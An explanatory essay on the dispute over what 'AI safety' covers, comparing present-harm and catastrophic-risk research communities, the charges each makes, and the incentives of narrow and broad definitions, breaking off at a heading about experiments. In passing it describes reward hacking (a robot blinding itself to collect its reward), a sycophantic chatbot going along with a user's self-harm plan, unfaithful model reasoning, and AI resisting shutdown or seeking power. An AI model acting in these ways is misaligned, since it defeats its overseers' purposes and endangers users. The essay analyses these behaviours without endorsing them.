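# The dispute over what counts as "AI safety": present harms, catastrophic risks and credit for safety work

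## What "AI safety" names and why two communities dispute it

"AI safety" names a field of research and policy that tries to stop artificial intelligence from doing harm, but people disagree about which harms it covers. Some use the term narrowly, for only the disasters that advanced AI might cause, such as a man-made pandemic or a loss of human control over AI systems. Others use it for any harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and harmful content. They would also count a job applicant whom a screening program turns down because of her race, or a schoolgirl whose classmates pass round a faked nude picture of her. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls roughly this broad view the "Safety Conception".

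Critics of the narrow boundary say it pulls attention and money away from harms that people already suffer (the diversion charge). Critics of the broad boundary say it lets AI developers count content moderation and ordinary product protection as safety work (the safety-credit charge).

### The two communities

The present-harm community works on damage that AI systems already do, often under the name "AI ethics". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The terms that appeared almost only in the ethics papers give a fair idea of the community's interests: racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition, and lack of "recourse", meaning that a person cannot contest a machine's decision about them. The community's two main venues are the conferences on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT)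 and on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018.

Its best-known voice is probably Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020. TIME reported that she lost that job after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Her co-authors on the paper, commonly called "Stochastic Parrots", included the linguist Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who later became chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face.

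The catastrophic-risk community works to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI, loss of control over it, and human extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the topics studied mostly by this community include AI agents that improve themselves, agents that collude with one another, and models whose written-out reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. The community has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its members post preprints (papers that no journal has yet reviewed), and some publish first on the web forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a critical article in Transformer, attributes these habits partly to haste. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, told the outlet that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years anywhere else.

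Several non-profits speak for this community in public, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, whose director is Dan Hendrycks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, have backed it since 2023. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community's formation to the early 2000s and to ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk (what might cause human extinction). Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people now.

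Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, trace much of the division between the two communities to a disagreement about likelihood. The catastrophic-risk side generally thinks that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. The present-harm side thinks this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. The two also differ in values, with one research agenda aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other putting first those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues insist, though, that the two-camp picture is a caricature and that plenty of people hold views from both camps or from neither.

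Their view has some support. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on making AI safe, and the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, an engineering concern that neither side campaigns on. Still, the two communities mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within one community or the other.

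### Four terms

In the catastrophic-risk community, *existential risk* means the risk of human extinction. Present-harm writers sometimes extend the term to whatever threatens the existence of a particular person or community, as the glossary of Bristow and colleagues records, so the two sides can misunderstand each other even when they use the same term. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) gives an example of the extinction sense. It argues that almost any goal takes resources to achieve, so a machine far more powerful than humans, with a goal that leaves out human well-being, would compete for the matter and energy that people need to live. The machine would win, and it would not have to hate anyone to do this harm.

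*Catastrophic risk* is the wider term, covering both extinction and disasters that kill very many people without wiping out humanity. For example, someone with little training in biology might use step-by-step help from an AI model to make a dangerous virus, then release it.

*Alignment* is work on making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the stock example of a failure, an imaginary cleaning robot whose designers reward it for an office free of messes. The robot switches off its own vision, finds no messes, and collects the reward. Researchers call this "reward hacking", which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose.

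*Content moderation* means detecting, refusing or removing prohibited material and acting against abusive accounts. For example, a user asks an image generator for a nude picture of a named classmate; a filter catches the request, the system refuses, and the company closes the account. The industry calls the teams that do this and protect users more generally "trust and safety", which adds to the confusion over terms. Moderation and alignment also overlap technically. A developer can put a filter in front of a model, but it can also train the model itself to refuse, using human feedback much as an alignment researcher would.

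### The label up to 2023

Early users of the term "AI safety" were concerned with very advanced machines. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a new field of "AI Safety Engineering" for systems of roughly human ability and above, in a paper published by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They contrasted it with "machine ethics", the academic study of which moral code to build into a machine. They complained that most machine ethics papers only argued over which school of philosophy to install, and that a machine cleverer than its makers could get round any simple rule they gave it. Yampolskiy had already made the case alone in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*. The practice of defining safety against ethics therefore goes at least as far back as these papers, although machine ethics is only one ancestor of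 today's AI ethics, which mainly studies what companies and governments do to people with machines.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the label towards ordinary engineering. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about "accidents": cases where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They named five problems. A robot may cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is faster. It may hack its reward. Its designers may be unable to check its work often enough ("scalable oversight"). It may try something disastrous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It may also fail in surroundings that differ from those it trained in. They wrote that these problems could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the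 discussion needlessly speculative.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put privacy, fairness, security, transparency and "abuse", meaning the use of AI to attack or harm people, in a closing list of related problems, and called research on them urgent and promising. The most cited early agenda for the field therefore defined AI safety in a way that matches neither community's definition today. It included a robot accidentally breaking a vase but excluded discrimination and the deliberate use of AI to kill people.

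Researchers who focus on present harms were disputing the label "AI safety" before it became front-page news. Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published in Wired that December, that effective altruism now drove the AI research agenda and was creating a race to spread harmful systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and of losing control of civilisation. It also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. Its demands included watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public funding for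 "technical AI safety research". The first source in its footnotes was the Stochastic Parrots paper.

On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but wrote that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now" was a privilege some people did not have.

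Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was first author of the 2016 paper that had found it unnecessary to invoke extreme scenarios. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble said the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing. But in June the editorial board of the journal Nature, which Bristow and colleagues quote, complained that talk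 of this kind let "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate on regulation.

### What the label brings with it

Money is the most obvious thing at stake. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder with roots in effective altruism. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Governments are spending money too. *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article published in Science in the summer of 2023, noted that the United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and was planning a summit on AI safety.

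The definition of "AI safety" also influences whom governments turn to for advice. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turning to the catastrophic-risk community for solutions once extinction was in the news. The definition also helps determine whether a government safety institute tests models for help with bioweapons or for bias against loan applicants. Official usage did not settle the question. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety. Some in the present-harm camp are wary of the word even when officials define it broadly. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, observed that a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI", although it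 counted threats to individuals and communities as safety risks.

For companies, the definition affects how large their safety effort appears. A developer's safety share is the part of its staff, computing power, money or publications that counts as safety work. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 20 work on alignment and catastrophic misuse and 130 on moderation and user protection. Its safety share of staff is 2% under the narrow boundary and 15% under the broad one. If it dismisses half of the 130 and hires ten alignment researchers, it can accurately report either a rise to about 3% under the narrow boundary or a fall to about 10% under the broad one. *AI safety on whose terms?* described a similar pattern, in which the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their trust and safety teams.

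### The charges as claims that could be false

The diversion charge is a causal claim. It holds only if defining AI safety by catastrophe has left documented harms with less public concern, news coverage, research, grant money or legislators' time than they would otherwise have received.

That comparison is easily confused with a simpler one. If funders give ten times as much to work on extinction as to work on discrimination, the gap may be unjust, but it does not show that any money moved from one to the other. A donor in the effective altruism movement who did not fund AI research might have bought malaria nets. Growth in research on bias does not refute the charge either, since that research could expand every year and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. The charge would be false if the two causes draw on separate pools of money and attention, or if alarm about catastrophe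 makes people more alert to AI harms in general. Bristow and colleagues report disagreement about how far one side's gain has to be the other's loss. Some on the catastrophic-risk side also dispute that there is any imbalance of resources.

Critics often conflate the warning that AI may cause a catastrophe with the decision to reserve the word "safety" for such warnings. A society could take the warning seriously and still define safety broadly, so evidence that warnings crowd out other concerns would only partly support the case against the narrow definition.

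The safety-credit charge holds only if two things are true. First, someone must count content moderation or product protection as AI safety work, whether the developer in its own publications or a government or rating body that accepts the developer's total. Second, the total must mislead a reader. The readers most likely to be misled are legislators who take a large safety budget as a sign that the company is working on loss of control, though an investor or an engineer choosing an employer could make the same mistake. The charge fails if developers list the items separately, or if readers already take "safety" to include moderation. It can hold even if the moderation is useful, since a company can do useful work against deepfakes and still get credit for something else.

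Some critics of the broad definition make a different complaint from the charge that developers pad their safety record. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, who called the mixing of extinction risk with diversity in generated images a "purposeful confusion of terms". Solana thought it benefited campaigners for diversity. Critics also accuse companies of safetywashing, or presenting something as safety progress when it is not, over their warnings about catastrophic risk. Transformer applies the word to company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then offer themselves as the careful people who ought to build the technology first.

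### A case that both communities claim

Chatbot-linked self-harm is hard to assign to either community. For example, a user in distress might talk to a chatbot every night for weeks, come to depend on it, and confide a plan to hurt himself. The chatbot might then go along with him instead of urging him to get help.

The present-harm community sees this as a documented harm from a product on sale, and asks who sold it, to whom, and with what protections. In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed "emotional over-reliance" on AI as a risk under ethics, and "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, under safety. Viewed as sycophancy, the same conversation is an alignment failure. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. A model can therefore learn to agree, which earns good ratings in most conversations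 but is dangerous in this one. On this reading, the chatbot, like the cleaning robot, met its measure without serving the purpose behind it.

A present-harm researcher may well refuse to describe these harms in terms of alignment. Bristow and colleagues note that "alignment" can serve as a euphemism, and Gebru and colleagues argue that accountability lies with the builders of a system and never with the system itself. On this view, if a company tuned its chatbot to keep people talking, the chatbot did what the company wanted, and calling the result "misalignment" obscures a business decision.

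The remedies are just as hard to sort. The company might add a filter that detects talk of suicide and shows a crisis line number, which is content moderation. It might also retrain the model to stop flattering people, and the researchers who do that may believe they are learning something about controlling far more powerful systems later. The narrow boundary excludes the filter and might include the retraining, depending on the researchers' stated purpose. Both count toward the safety total under the broad boundary.

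## Arguments for a narrow and a broad definition

The most developed defence of the broad definition comes from philosophy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a Safety Conception, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. The definition applies whatever the size of the harm and whether or not the system exists yet, so research on a biased hiring program counts as fully as research on a future machine that might resist shutdown.

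Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with this if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that the field often behaves as if it were false. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, and an *operative* concept, which actually determines how they sort cases. For example, an employer may sincerely claim to hire on merit yet interview only graduates of two universities. Merit is then the manifest concept, and a degree from one of those universities is the operative one.

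To show a gap of this kind in AI safety, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare general definitions with the way people in the field talk. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" referred to harmful behaviour in general. But the AI Alignment Forum's welcome page gives the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilisation as the main reason the site exists, and a 2022 guide by the researcher Sam Bowman uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system roughly as capable as a person across most tasks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this concept the Catastrophic Conception, the idea that AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. Their quotations show that prominent people use the term this way, but not how many do.

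### Why they prefer the broad concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what unites the field's standard research programmes and whether it helps to reduce the harm AI does.

Supporters of a broad definition point out that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers study how to make a model withstand hostile inputs, how to train it on human feedback, and how to work out what goes on inside it. None of this work is specific to catastrophic risks. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both. A definition that admits only catastrophic risk would include some of this research and exclude other research that is closely related.

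A defender of the narrow definition can accept all of that and still argue that shared methods don't settle which problem gives a field its name. Epidemiologists use the same statistics as marketing departments, but epidemiology still has its own subject. On this view, shared methods are a reason for the two communities to read each other's papers.

In their practical argument for a broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", people rank projects by how much harm they can expect each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows how to prevent harm. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", people and governments consider only catastrophic harms from future systems, so other projects automatically rank lower, however useful they are. They add that the narrow concept invites gatekeeping. If two teams ran nearly identical experiments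 on a current chatbot and only one added an argument about future systems, only that team's work would count as "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, since the word would refer only to dangers that have not arrived.

They consider the objection that a community that cares about every harm might neglect the worst ones. They reply that if work on catastrophe prevents more harm than the alternatives, the Safe Scenario will still put it first, but no longer automatically. They suspect that this work would not come first.

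They reject an "Engineering Conception" for the same reason. It treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that assesses hazards in aircraft and power stations, so it would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license large models.

The Safety Conception is broad, but it still excludes part of what the present-harm community works on. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions about who may legitimately hold power, much work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and some research on recourse. Such research can help a rejected applicant contest a decision without necessarily making the system less harmful.

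### Does a broad field imply a broad budget line?

The Safety Conception, a broad definition of AI safety, does not require a funder or developer to report a single total for safety. A medical school treats both dermatology and oncology as medicine and can still publish what it spends on each. If anything, the Safety Conception requires separate figures, because nobody can move money to the most useful projects without knowing how much each kind of project already receives.

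The Safety Conception applies to research projects, which matters for content moderation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list content filters among the techniques for reducing harm from deployed models, so a study that improves such a filter counts as AI safety. Paying several hundred people to review flagged accounts is useful but hardly a research project, so a developer that cited the Safety Conception to justify adding their salaries to its safety budget would be stretching the definition.

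They also conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which would make it harder to account for the two kinds of work separately. Merging the teams might well improve the work, since people studying toxic output and people studying deception could learn from each other. But separate teams are the easiest thing for an outsider to count. A company that merged them would need to label projects by purpose to show how much effort went to loss of control.

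The practical argument has a larger weakness, which is that it makes a favourable assumption only about the broad definition. The Safe Scenario stipulates that people rank projects correctly, which no real research community does. Researchers favour what they can publish, companies favour what protects their products, and legislators respond to recent news. If the argument also assumed that a well-funded field of AI ethics worked alongside a narrow field of AI safety, hardly any useful project would go undone under the narrow definition either. The argument shows that somebody must work on bias and privacy and that governments should listen to them, but it gives much less reason to think that this work must be called safety.

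A broad definition of AI safety does not guarantee funding for work on present harms. A funder who thinks extinction is reasonably likely and ranks projects by expected harm will support the same projects under either definition.

### The case for a narrow boundary

The case for a narrow definition starts from the severity of catastrophic risks. Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone in 2023 that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes this remark in order to criticise it. Even a small probability of extinction can imply a large expected loss. If there is one chance in a thousand that AI kills all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives, which would outweigh most documented harms from AI even without counting future generations. At one chance in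 a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and the comparison is less one-sided. The argument therefore depends heavily on a probability that the two communities dispute.

Expected deaths do not capture whether a harm is irreversible. When investigators find that a lending program discriminates, a regulator can order the bank to stop and to compensate applicants, then write a better rule. The losses are real, but society learns from them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that if superintelligent AI does threaten human existence, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Some safety work would then have to be done before there is evidence of the danger. A broad field that rewards measurable results on existing systems might undervalue that work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves count it as an advantage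 of research on existing systems that such research is easier to do and to assess.

Still, a problem's severity is a reason to give it priority, not to reserve the term "AI safety" for it. Medicine covers eczema as well as cancer, although cancer kills more people. Defenders of the narrow definition need a further reason, and the usual one is that people cannot keep track of a problem that has no name of its own. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, is a history of "AI existential safety", defined as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. An outsider can use a term like that to ask a company how many people work on the problem and get a usable answer. If the outsider asks how many work on "safety", most of the people counted may be moderators.

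Another objection to the broad definition is that it lends urgency to routine work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety broadly, as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, but suggests that the gravity of the extreme scenarios helped make the label prominent and broad. If so, a routine product filter filed under "AI safety" gains some of the seriousness that people attach to extinction, and the total amount of safety work can look healthy while extreme risks get too little attention.

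### How the words drifted

According to David Krueger in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, the catastrophic-risk community partly diluted the term "AI safety" itself. Krueger, a long-standing member of that community and a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, says people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by grouping it with ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". This is one participant's reading of other people's motives, and Yampolskiy and Fox were already writing about "AI safety engineering" for very advanced machines. But Krueger's account fits the 2016 paper, which set superintelligence aside.

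The plan partly worked, but researchers with no interest in extinction risk also began calling themselves AI safety researchers, which diluted the term. Others promoted "AI existential safety" to undo the dilution. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the institute, was happy with "AI safety" but did not use "AI existential safety". For a while people also spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger disliked these terms because they implied that extinction was a distant worry and grouped fairness research with work on car crashes, although different people worked on the two problems. More recently "AI safety" has again become shorthand for preventing extinction, though it still covers a wider set of concerns in documents such as the International AI Safety Report.

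Krueger also describes a political drawback of a broad label, which is that it can expose work on catastrophic risks to hostility aimed at something else. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests conflated safety with "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias.

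Coining a narrower term solved the problem only temporarily. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that "alignment" originally meant the hard technical problem of making an AI system whose goals match yours so well that you can safely delegate to it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could translate "apple" if a user typed a list of fruit in English and French and left the last entry blank, but it did not follow plain instructions. Alignment techniques turned this sort of model into a product that anyone could use. Researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting a model to do what people ask, which is easier than giving it goals that match theirs.

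Krueger thinks each of these confusions makes the situation look better than it is. When a company reports that its model is "very aligned", it may mean only that the model seems well behaved to its developers. Verifying that is a separate problem, which Krueger calls assurance and considers unsolved.

The history weakens the argument for reserving the word "safety" for preventing extinction. People who need a precise name for that work can call it "existential safety". But "alignment" was a precise name too, and its meaning broadened as soon as it became commercially useful. A company's description of what its staff actually do will stay informative for longer than either word.

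### Concept creep

Krueger's history covers one community. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) goes further back and starts with safety science, the discipline behind the standards for cars, railways and industrial control systems. In that field, a system is safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers have traditionally had in mind deaths, burns, broken bones and severe psychological injury. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way concepts of harm expand over time. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and to milder acts, including unintentional ones.

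Fearnley and Habli find that the concept of safety in AI has spread both sideways and downwards. It now covers new kinds of harm, including existential risk and systemic injustice such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy. It also covers milder harms, such as anxiety, loneliness and low mood from using chatbots or social media. They attribute the change largely to the technology. A nuclear plant has a fixed boundary and known ways of failing, whereas a chatbot talks to millions of people about anything and adapts to each of them.

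On this analysis, neither community can claim the original meaning of "safety", since discrimination and extinction are both later additions. The claim is less convincing for extinction, because death is the central harm in safety science and killing everyone looks like more of the same harm. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value, which railway engineers never had to assess. The result also depends on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli chose safety science partly because its definition is clear, but the early papers on "AI safety" were already about superhuman machines. The meaning has crept if one starts from engineering, but if one starts from the AI literature, the spread to less severe harms and the addition of injustice are easier to see than the addition of extinction.

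They decline to say whether the expansion is good overall. One benefit is that risk assessors look at more of what a system does, including how one harm leads to another. A less obvious benefit is that broad usage can make individual claims more precise, if somebody insists on the details. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" could mean many things, the people writing the case have to state which harms they considered, how they reduced them, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

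One objection to a broad definition is that it gives safety work too many jobs. Fearnley and Habli quote Semafor's Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the American agency for preventing physical injury at work also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. They also describe factions among researchers. Some complain that safety now means every value under the sun, and others are unwilling to work under a label they associate with extinction. At worst, they write, treating different properties as one makes safetywashing easier, because a developer can present a general improvement in its model as a gain in safety.

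In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise that adds psychological harm to the traditional list but leaves out systemic harm. They exclude systemic harm because they think existing safety methods cannot address it, not because they consider it unimportant. An engineer can estimate how often a chatbot worsens a user's distress, but has no comparable way to estimate its effect on the fairness of a society. Under this definition, chatbot-linked self-harm is a safety matter, while discrimination mostly belongs to another discipline.

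### The diversion argument at its strongest

In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all AI researchers in universities or at Google, published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in the magazine Noema. The essay responds to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and sets out a causal model of how diversion is supposed to happen.

1. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and money goes to whatever people have identified as a priority.
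2. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public concern bunches around a few topics.
3. Extinction is so terrible that, in a calculation that multiplies how bad an outcome is by how likely it is, it can outrank every other harm even at a tiny probability.
4. Once prominent people treat it as a priority, attention and resources move towards it and away from surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs.
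5. Rules written with superintelligence in mind fit present harms badly. Limits on openly released models, for example, might keep a dangerous system out of circulation but also obstruct transparency and protect monopolies.

Richards and colleagues compare the third step to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. They observe that societies do not usually reason this way. For example, governments spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike, which could end civilisation. They do not want research on extinction to stop, and they concede that talk of rogue AI may draw attention to AI safety in general.

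In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other. But they argue that this fails when longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, because no harm to people alive today can outweigh the result. They also think the framing suits companies, because profits will continue if superintelligence stays under control and will no longer matter if it doesn't. Worrying about it in public therefore costs a business nothing in the near term.

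Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist whose work with Gebru exposed unequal error rates in face-analysis software, disputes the assumption that present harms are the milder ones. In Strickland's interview *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she said the "x-risk" that concerned her was being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. AI can kill people slowly, she argued, by leaving them without adequate health care, housing or economic opportunity. She has also said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. If she is right about the slow deaths, a legislator who puts extinction first is weighing possible deaths against actual ones. Swoboda and colleagues complain that her book *Unmasking AI* moves between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. That is a fair point about categories, but it doesn't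 make the death of a patient denied care by a program any less serious. Her argument does not address the fact that extinction is irreversible, whereas a health system can correct its program.

Most of these arguments are about warnings, but Silva and Oduro's is about the definition itself, so it bears more directly on the narrow definition. Large developers publish frameworks that specify which dangerous abilities in a model will trigger extra safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for racial discrimination. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's, under which an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Silva and Oduro argue that these frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the tests then influence which research can get funded and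 published. This could happen even if nobody were alarmed about extinction. Their argument is plausible, but they assert the links between frameworks, tests and grants without measuring them.

### Whether the concerns compete or complement each other

The Noema essay's claim that giving priority to extinction "necessarily" diverts resources is too strong. It holds if the total is fixed, but a frightening topic can also bring in new money and people. Richards and colleagues list work that serves both causes, such as detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges in a model without any engineer intending it. They also claim that attention to extinction weakens work on known harms, but not the reverse. Finite attention alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because it would limit both sides equally. The asymmetry also depends on their belief that humanity will pass visible checkpoints on the way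 to a dangerous superintelligence, such as a fully automated economy, and can act when it reaches them. They say that reaching a checkpoint would be a reason to give the risk more priority.

The most careful philosophical examination of the diversion argument is by Swoboda and colleagues, who reconstruct it from newspaper and magazine pieces and call it the Distraction Argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to draft laws for systems that do not yet exist. The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues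 ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Defenders of work on catastrophic risks see mostly weak links between warnings about those risks and investment, executives' influence over policy, or neglect of present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, but they attribute this more to ChatGPT than to the warnings. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. Companies also react quickly to present embarrassments. In 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

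The last example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bill that fails still takes up legislators' time. Swoboda and colleagues also say little about the Noema essay's premise of limited attention, on which the causal model mostly depends. They discuss the essay at length, but under a separate argument about checkpoints, and answer the premise only by saying that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, someone worried about present harms might spend a safety budget on removing bias and abuse from training data, and someone worried about extinction might think that money wasted.

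The claim that work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks complement each other is most convincing for technical research, since better methods for seeing inside a model could help with both discrimination and deception. It is much less convincing when the two compete for a legislator's limited time or a foundation's limited money. The philosophical analysis shows that warnings about catastrophe do not necessarily divert attention or resources from present harms. Experiments and funding records are needed to determine whether they do in practice.

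### What each boundary rewards

The two definitions give companies different incentives, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that under the international standard on safety, society's values determine which risks are tolerable, while developers' frameworks leave that judgement largely to the developer. Under the narrow definition, a company can therefore earn credit for staying within limits it set itself. Broad language also has attractions for companies. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 safety documents from three chatbot makers and found that the companies presented risk as expansive and urgent, and spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments without making clear who was accountable.

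Regulators may also find a vague definition useful. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate around it. The drawback is that a model could satisfy California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risk and still fail the White House's 2022 blueprint, or vice versa.

| Actor | Narrow boundary rewards | Narrow boundary leaves unrewarded | Broad boundary rewards | Broad boundary leaves unrewarded |
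|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Presenting an experiment on today's models as a step towards controlling future ones | The same experiment without that framing; audits of hiring or lending programs | Any work that reduces harm from AI, especially harm that is measurable now | Theory about systems that do not exist yet; work on legitimacy and justice |
| Funder | Concentrating grants on one neglected problem | Projects on bias, privacy or harmful content, however effective | Comparing all harms on merit; paying for methods that serve both communities | Checking how much of the total reaches work on loss of control |
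| Developer | Publishing limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, often limits it set itself | Moderation, protection of children, tests for discrimination | Moderation and product protection that customers already demand | Costly alignment research with no benefit to the current product |
| Regulator | Rules for a few large developers, with thresholds for dangerous abilities | Harm from small or specialised systems; enforcement of civil rights | Visible action on harms that voters recognise; wide coalitions | Preventing rare disasters, where success is invisible; choosing between priorities |

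## Experiments on whether catastrophe warnings reduce concern about present harms

One version of the diversion charge predicts that people who hear about extinction risk from AI become less worried about discrimination or deepfakes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

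### How the experiments worked

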